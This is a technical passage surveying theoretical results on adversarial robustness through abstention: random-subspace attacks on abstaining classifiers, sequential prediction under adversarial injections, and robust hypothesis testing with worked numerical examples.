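To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker's line has to pass within τ of a training point from another class. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest such point. In a feature space with $n_2$ dimensions, few directions lead to so small a target. If the attacker's subspace has $n_3$ dimensions, the main term of the bound on his success is

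$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r\sqrt{1-n_3/n_2}}\right)^{n_2-n_3}$$

where c is a constant. Take m = 50,000, τ = r/10 and, for simplicity, c = 1. With 128 feature dimensions and a random line, the value is about 10⁻¹²². If the attacker gets 64 of the 128 dimensions, it is still about 10⁻⁵⁰. With only 3 feature dimensions and a random line it is 750, which says nothing.

The result requires classes that are far apart compared with τ. For the classifier to answer often, most non-adversarial inputs must lie within τ of a training point of their own class. A smaller τ makes attacks harder but refusals more common. Balcan and colleagues give a method for choosing τ and σ from data that provably approaches the best trade-off.

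Theorem 4 would apply here if the defender knew the subspace. Two moves within a subspace combine into a single move within it, as with changes to an image's border. The defender could therefore search the subspace through the attacked point, find the region near the original, and answer with its label. A classifier that always answers fails because the subspace is random and hidden from it.

Randomness is also the assumption least likely to hold for real attackers. Balcan and colleagues give changes in brightness, contrast or rotation as examples of what the model might describe. But an attacker with access to gradients can choose the direction. With the feature adversary that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used in 2020, the attacker can move an input towards a training point from another class, and if it gets within τ of that point, the rule accepts the wrong label.

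Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on features from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to images that belong together. The rule did much better than methods that cannot abstain. But the attacker in these tests moved the features within the random-subspace model, so the results do not show how well the rule works against an attacker who changes pixels.

### Attacked inputs in a stream

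Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives and cannot wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives one input in each of T rounds. Before each round, an adversary decides whether to let through an honest input, drawn from a fixed distribution, or to inject one of its own. The learner answers or abstains and then sees the correct label, but never finds out which inputs the adversary injected. Wrong answers count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only in rounds with honest inputs. Under Chow's rule, by contrast, every abstention counts.

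Injected inputs carry their correct labels, so this is a clean-label attack, but it can still cause many errors in a learner that must answer. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is positive above some unknown threshold. The adversary always submits the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold. If the adversary chose the threshold at random, any guess is wrong half the time, for as many rounds as the attack lasts. This happens even though threshold functions have a VC dimension of only 1.

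If the learner knows the distribution of honest inputs, abstention nearly removes the problem. Goel and colleagues designed a learner whose total of mistakes and honest abstentions is of the order of d² log T, however many inputs the adversary injects. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced this to d log T. They measure the remaining uncertainty by

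$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V)$$

where V is the set of classifiers that fit all the labels so far, $\rho_k(V)$ is the probability that V shatters k honest draws, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. For each new input, the learner computes what Θ would become under each of the two labels. If both values would stay above three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger value, so that a mistake always cuts Θ by at least a quarter.

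For thresholds with honest inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, Θ is 1 + β times the length of the interval where the threshold could still lie. With β = T = 1,000,000, Θ starts at 1,000,001. If the first input is 0.3, a positive label would leave an interval of length 0.3 and a negative label one of length 0.7, so the learner answers "negative". If that is wrong, Θ drops to 300,001. The learner can abstain only when the interval is shorter than a millionth. The adversary may keep submitting midpoints, but abstaining on them carries no penalty, and an honest input almost never lands in so short an interval. Over the million rounds, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, abstains on fewer than one honest input. For a general class, the limits are 48d mistakes and an average of two abstentions on honest inputs.

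Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption, however. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the 2023 algorithm needs exact answers to questions about the distribution, and that estimating those answers naively would take a number of samples that grows like T to a power proportional to d.

They also prove that without this knowledge, some classes with a VC dimension of only 1 force every learner to have a total error of order √T or more. The proof uses a tree in which the correct label is positive along one hidden path and negative elsewhere. The adversary divides the T rounds into about √T blocks. In each block, the inputs are random branches from the next point on the path, and about one branch in √T continues the path. The inputs in one randomly chosen block are not adversarial, but they look just like those in the other blocks.

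If the learner abstains, the chance that the round was honest is about 1/√T. If it answers "negative", its best guess, the chance of a mistake is also on the order of 1/√T until the right branch appears, which never happens in about a third of the blocks. What the learner finds out in one block doesn't help in the next, so the expected cost over T rounds is on the order of √T. For a million rounds, the error is on the order of 1,000, compared with at most 48 mistakes when the learner knows the distribution.

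Blanchard and colleagues settled the trade-off between mistakes and honest abstentions for an adversary who fixes his injections in advance. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep mistakes to the order of $T^{\alpha}$ and honest abstentions to the order of $dT^{1-\alpha}$, and on some classes no learner does better. With T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and α = 1/2, that is about 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 honest abstentions, ignoring constants. Raising α to 2/3 gives about 10,000 mistakes and 1,000 honest abstentions. Essentially the same guarantee holds when the learner sees the label only on rounds when it answers.

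If the adversary can react to what the learner does, the known bounds are looser. Edelman and Goel bounded the total at about $T^{2/3}$ for straight-line boundaries in the plane and left three or more dimensions open. Blanchard and colleagues' bounds cover linear classifiers in any number of dimensions $p$, but they include a term of order $p^5\log^5 T$. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, $p^5$ alone is about $3 \times 10^{17}$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for linear classifiers on images, let alone deep networks.

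All these results assume that some classifier in the class labels every input correctly. Heinzler's (2025) master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrects inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs and allows for noise that flips some labels at random. With this noise, the learner can no longer discard a classifier for disagreeing with a single label. Heinzler gives a learner that handles the noise, but only for threshold functions.

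The main results of this line of work are theorems and include no tests on image classifiers. Running the learner requires knowing which sets of points the remaining classifiers can shatter, which nobody can compute for a deep network. The model also fits best where the correct labels become available automatically. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a computer that guesses which branch of a program will run next and finds out moments later. A photo service, however, may never learn the correct label.

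### Many samples and one decision

Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, study a simpler decision for which they can calculate the loss from abstaining exactly. A detector receives n samples, all from one of two known distributions, and must decide which. An adversary may have replaced a share ε of the samples. The detector may abstain, but abstaining counts as an error if there was no adversary.

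For large n, each kind of error has a probability of roughly $2^{-\lambda n}$, so a larger exponent λ means the probability shrinks faster. The best detector compares the observed frequencies with each distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the exponent of the probability that one distribution produces the frequencies of another. It answers if the divergence from one of the two distributions is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. The designer chooses the threshold, which sets the exponent for honest errors.

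Suppose a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, a case Managoli and colleagues also plot. The table applies their formula for an adversary who sees all the tosses and picks which to replace. The rules treat the two coins alike.

| Exponent for honest errors | Share of heads needed to answer "90% coin" | Exponent for wrong answers, 20% of tosses replaced | Share he must replace to win routinely |
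|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (never abstains) | 50% | 0.22 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 0.77 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 0.98 | 67% |

With 100 tosses, going from the top row to the bottom row reduces the chance that the adversary causes a wrong answer from about 2⁻²² to 2⁻⁹⁸. It also raises the chance of an error or abstention without an adversary from about 2⁻⁷⁴ to 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Theorem 4 applies here because the number of replaced tosses is a distance, and the last column shows its factor of 2. As the designer accepts more abstentions on honest inputs, the share of heads needed approaches 90%, and the share of tosses the adversary must replace approaches 80%, twice the 40% that defeats a detector forced to answer.

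Managoli and colleagues also consider weaker adversaries, who can replace samples only at random positions. The same detector is optimal against these adversaries, and they can achieve the same exponent without seeing any of the samples as they can after seeing them all.

These formulas require two known distributions over a finite set of symbols, and many independent samples that all have the same correct answer. An image classifier usually gets a single photograph, and nobody knows the distribution of cat photographs. The published numerical results are plots for samples with two possible values.
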